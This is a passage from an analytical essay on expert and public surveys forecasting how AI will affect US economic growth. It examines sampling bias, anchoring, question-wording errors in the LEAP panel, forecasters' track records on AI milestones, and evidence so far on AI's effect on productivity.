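The team corrected for experience and continent by weighting some people's answers up to 13 times as heavily as others'. The all-things-considered growth forecasts stayed at 2.5 per cent. In the rapid scenario, the forecast for 2025–2030 fell from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent, and the one for the late 2040s fell by half a percentage point. That half point is small compared with the economists' uncertainty, but it is a third of the difference in growth they expect between rapid and slow AI progress in the late 2040s.

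Weights can't correct for differences between the people who agreed to take part and similar people who declined. An economist who spends eight hours forecasting the effects of AI probably finds the subject more important than one who ignores the invitation, which would push the forecasts up. The sample has only two famous economists. Adding more would lower the forecasts slightly if they resemble the other senior economists.

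For AI companies, the bias may be in the opposite direction, toward people who expect less from AI. The lists of their staff had 2,209 names before the team removed duplicates, and 30 people finished the survey. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor by a superforecaster who took part, suggests that perhaps only the employees who expected the least from AI were willing to take time off from building it.

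Differences in who chose to take part could hide a large gap between AI experts and economists, but they are unlikely to hide a majority of economists who expect explosive growth. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 per cent or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. If people with such forecasts were only a third as likely to take part as everyone else, they would make up half of the invited experts, whose median forecast would be about 10 per cent instead of 5.3. The same difference in participation would raise the economists' median only from 3.5 to about 4.5 per cent, because few economists gave very high forecasts.

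### Past growth beside the answer box

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Respondents saw a graph of past US growth next to the boxes for their forecasts, which Karger and colleagues give as a possible reason why the forecasts were so cautious. The question also included an example to explain annual averages, in which the economy grew by 2.5 per cent in one year and 2.9 per cent in the next. The median forecast in each of the four groups was 2.4 or 2.5 per cent for the years to 2030.

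The graph could have raised some forecasts, since official projections are lower than recent growth. But in the rapid scenario, an anchor at 2.4 per cent would almost certainly pull forecasts down. If the graph halved the distance between respondents' forecasts and 2.4 per cent, then without it the economists would have forecast 4.6 per cent growth for the late 2040s instead of 3.5, and the AI experts 8.2 instead of 5.3. The graph would have had to cut that distance by 96 per cent to bring the economists' forecast down from 30 per cent. Anchoring could plausibly explain a few percentage points of the gap, but not most of it.

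Nobody has published a version of the survey without the graph, so any estimate of the graph's effect is a guess. Removing the graph would also have a drawback, because some respondents would not know how fast the economy normally grows.

### Emails about unusual answers

After the first round of answers, the research team emailed people whose forecasts looked inconsistent or surprising and invited them to reconsider. These included anyone who forecast growth above 30 per cent or below −2 per cent, or who expected AI to push growth in the opposite direction from what more than 85 per cent of participants expected. The emails said that nobody had to change an answer that reflected their real beliefs, but a busy respondent could easily take one as a hint to change it anyway.

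The table shows median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario before and after this step, which also removed some answers that remained contradictory.

| Group | 2025–2030, before | 2025–2030, after | 2045–2050, before | 2045–2050, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 4.0% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

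The checks lowered the medians by up to half a point and raised none of them. They may have had a larger effect on the highest individual answers, but medians wouldn't show that.

The main growth results exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, so they cover 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. *Groupthink*, a blog post by a linguist, drafted with AI help, objects that this selects people who are good at statistics. Members of the public were paid $30 or $40 to answer questions that involved percentiles, annual averages and the opinions of imaginary experts. The criticism is fair for the public's results, but it hardly affects the economists'.

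Karger and colleagues fitted probability curves to each person's answers and found that between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists' curves were inconsistent with their scenario probabilities, depending on the question and period. The paper's appendix has a lower figure, 7 per cent, for growth to 2030. Leaving these people out does not change the median growth forecasts, but the inconsistencies make the estimate of how much AI progress explains forecasters' disagreement less reliable.

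### Predicting what a panel will say

In November 2025 the first LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. That was not what the experts had been asked. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
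- What share of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose rapid progress. A footnote described this as a question about which option would be the most common choice, and the main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

The three questions can have quite different answers. In titotal's example, an expert sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to pick "rapid" with 90 per cent probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20 per cent probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

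0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36 per cent

A respondent's best answer about the panel's share depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise squared error, as LEAP does, she should give the mean of the shares she thinks possible, which titotal puts at about 35 per cent. If they penalise absolute error, she should give the median, about 20 per cent.

Yarrow Bouchard had raised the problem first, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). In Bouchard's example, researchers ask what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland erupted between now and then. Experts will know whether it erupted, so the true share will be close to 0 or 100 per cent. Someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not might therefore answer 100, and someone who thinks it slightly less likely might answer 0, even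 though both put the chance of an eruption near 50 per cent.

It is unclear which question the experts thought they were answering. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger defended asking experts to predict what a panel would choose, because researchers can score those forecasts in 2030 even if people still disagree about what "rapid" means. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's results. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but wanted a direct question about AI progress alongside the questions that can be scored.

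Karger and colleagues' economists answered the second question on titotal's list, so their 14 per cent is also not quite a probability of rapid progress. Suppose they expect the panel to be wrong a tenth of the time, whether or not progress is rapid. An answer of 14 per cent then implies only a 5 per cent chance of rapid progress, since 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. Using 5 per cent instead would barely change the overall growth forecast, because the economists expect little extra growth from rapid progress. The forecasts within the rapid scenario don't depend on its probability.

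### Scenarios with no stall

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow", and Bouchard worried that such ambitious scenarios made fast progress seem normal.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents choose the scenario that fits *best*, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The author also said that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. When respondents disagree this much about how advanced AI already is, no set of three scenarios would suit everyone.

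If Bouchard is right, the surveys overstate how much AI progress experts expect, and the all-things-considered growth forecasts may be slightly too high.

Small changes in wording can matter far more in other surveys. When AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at all *tasks*, the median answer was 2047. When it asked about *occupations* instead, the median was 2116, 69 years later. LEAP is running experiments on how wording affects its results.

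### A forecast of 32 per cent

*FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* contains the sharpest criticism from a participant, a blogger who gave rapid AI progress a 49 per cent chance and slow progress 3 per cent in LEAP's February 2026 survey. The median forecast for US growth was 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11 per cent and a 90th of 85 per cent. At 32 per cent a year, output would grow about 260-fold in twenty years.

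The blogger thinks many of the survey's forecasts will turn out too cautious by a factor of ten or so, and offers several explanations besides anchoring. Participants may have imagined AI that improves quickly until 2030 and then stops. They may also have taken adoption rates from earlier technologies, although capable AI could start and run new companies that replace those slow to adopt it. Few participants seemed to treat AI as an addition to the workforce. Output grows when the human population grows, and copying AI workers could have the same effect much faster.

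The point about 2030 is a good one, because the scenarios stop there. The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and rapid scenarios, so the choice of scenario made little difference to the blogger's forecast for 2050.

But one participant's reasons don't show how the others thought. The blogger gave rapid progress a higher probability than any other superforecaster in the survey did, and admits to still being confused by the extent of the disagreement. A forecast of 32 per cent also assumes that none of the usual obstacles, such as land, energy or regulation, slows growth much for two decades. The criticism is a better argument for raising the probability of high growth than for a best guess of 32 per cent.

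### The record on AI

Forecasters' past predictions about AI are easier to check, and some have been much too cautious. In the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published a review of the tournament's short-term forecasts in September 2025.

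One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is unreliable, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about one time in 43. But the surprise is evidence in favour of people who thought the event more likely. Someone who had given it a 30 per cent chance would deserve 13 times as much credit for this question as the superforecasters, and the AI experts would deserve almost four times as much.

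In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's experts a harder mathematical question: how likely was AI to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize? The median expert put the chance at 60 per cent by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 81 per cent or more, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30 per cent or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026.

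The median expert was right to think this more likely than not, but probably expected it much later. A constant chance of about 6 per cent a year gives a 60 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2040, but only about an 8 per cent chance by November 2026. Most experts would presumably have given a lower figure for that first year and a half, because they expected AI to keep improving.

Both surprises were in mathematics, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so they may be weak evidence about robots or office work. But AI progressed faster than forecast both times, which is a reason to give the rapid scenario a higher probability than the 10 per cent that the median economist and superforecaster gave it. Superforecasters earned their good reputation on geopolitical questions, and given these results, it should not add much weight to their forecasts about AI.

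### The record on growth

Economists who underestimate how fast AI will progress are not necessarily wrong about growth. Judging by their own scenario forecasts, correcting only their views on AI progress would raise their growth forecasts by at most about one percentage point. A larger correction would need evidence that they misjudge the economic effects of capable AI, and no economy has yet had AI as capable as that in the rapid scenario.

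The closest test of these surveys is how well economists foresaw earlier changes in growth, and their forecasts from the late 1990s are not encouraging. In early 1997 the Congressional Budget Office projected growth of a little over 2 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. The economy then grew by more than 4 per cent in every year from 1997 to 2000. Computers, the main cause of the boom, were already common in offices by the time of the forecast.

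The miss was about two percentage points a year, roughly twice what the economists now expect rapid AI progress to add. With a similar miss today, growth in the rapid scenario would be 5 or 6 per cent instead of 3.5. The past miss is much weaker evidence that growth could reach 30 per cent. Forecasters who stay close to the trend miss every acceleration, but they are right in most years, and people who predict a break from the trend are usually wrong.

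Karger and colleagues also asked for some forecasts that can soon be checked, including US growth and labour productivity between the last quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the yearly revenue of the largest AI company at the end of 2026. The revenue forecasts will help show who underestimated demand for AI. The growth forecasts will be less informative, because an ordinary change in trade or interest rates can move one year's growth by more than economists expect AI to.

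### What AI has done to output so far

As of March 2026, AI had had no clear effect on total US output or productivity. Karger and colleagues reviewed the evidence and describe the overall effect as hard to separate from normal fluctuations. Recent productivity figures also conflict, since output per hour has grown fast but total factor productivity has barely grown.

The clearest signs of AI's effect on the economy are in the job market, but they are disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Other researchers found that the overall mix of occupations had changed little and that wages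 in exposed sectors had not fallen.

One would expect a small effect, because people were using AI so little at work. A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI assisted between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent of US work hours in late 2024. If AI made each of those hours a third more productive, which is a generous assumption, output would have been between 0.4 and 1.8 per cent higher.

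The economists in the survey expect generative AI to assist 10 per cent of work hours by 2030, or 24 per cent if progress is rapid. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel expects 18 per cent without assuming rapid progress, so the two panels differ substantially even on near-term adoption.

These adoption forecasts help to explain the economists' growth forecasts. If AI use starts at 3.35 per cent of hours, the middle of the St. Louis range, and the gain stays at a third, a rise to 24 per cent by 2030 adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. A rise to 8 per cent, the economists' forecast for the slow scenario, adds 0.3. The difference is about one point, close to the 1.3 points between their growth forecasts for the two scenarios. The economists seem to be picturing AI that helps people with a quarter of their work, even in a world where it could do most of that work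 alone. If companies let AI work by itself, counting assisted hours would miss most of its output.

The absence of a visible effect is weak evidence against a modest acceleration, because productivity figures are so noisy. In the survey's own example, US total factor productivity rose by 3.8 per cent in one year and fell by 1.1 per cent in the next. Suppose yearly growth typically strays 1.5 points from its trend, and a change counts as clear once it is twice the margin of error of the average. The years needed to see an acceleration of *x* points are then

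(2 × 1.5 / *x*)²

A rise of one percentage point in the growth rate would take nine years to show up in the data. The 0.23-point rise that economists expect by 2030 would take about 170 years, while a ten-point jump would be obvious in the first year. The growth figures up to early 2026 therefore rule out explosive growth that has already begun, but they can't show whether AI has started to add the few tenths of a point that most economists expect.
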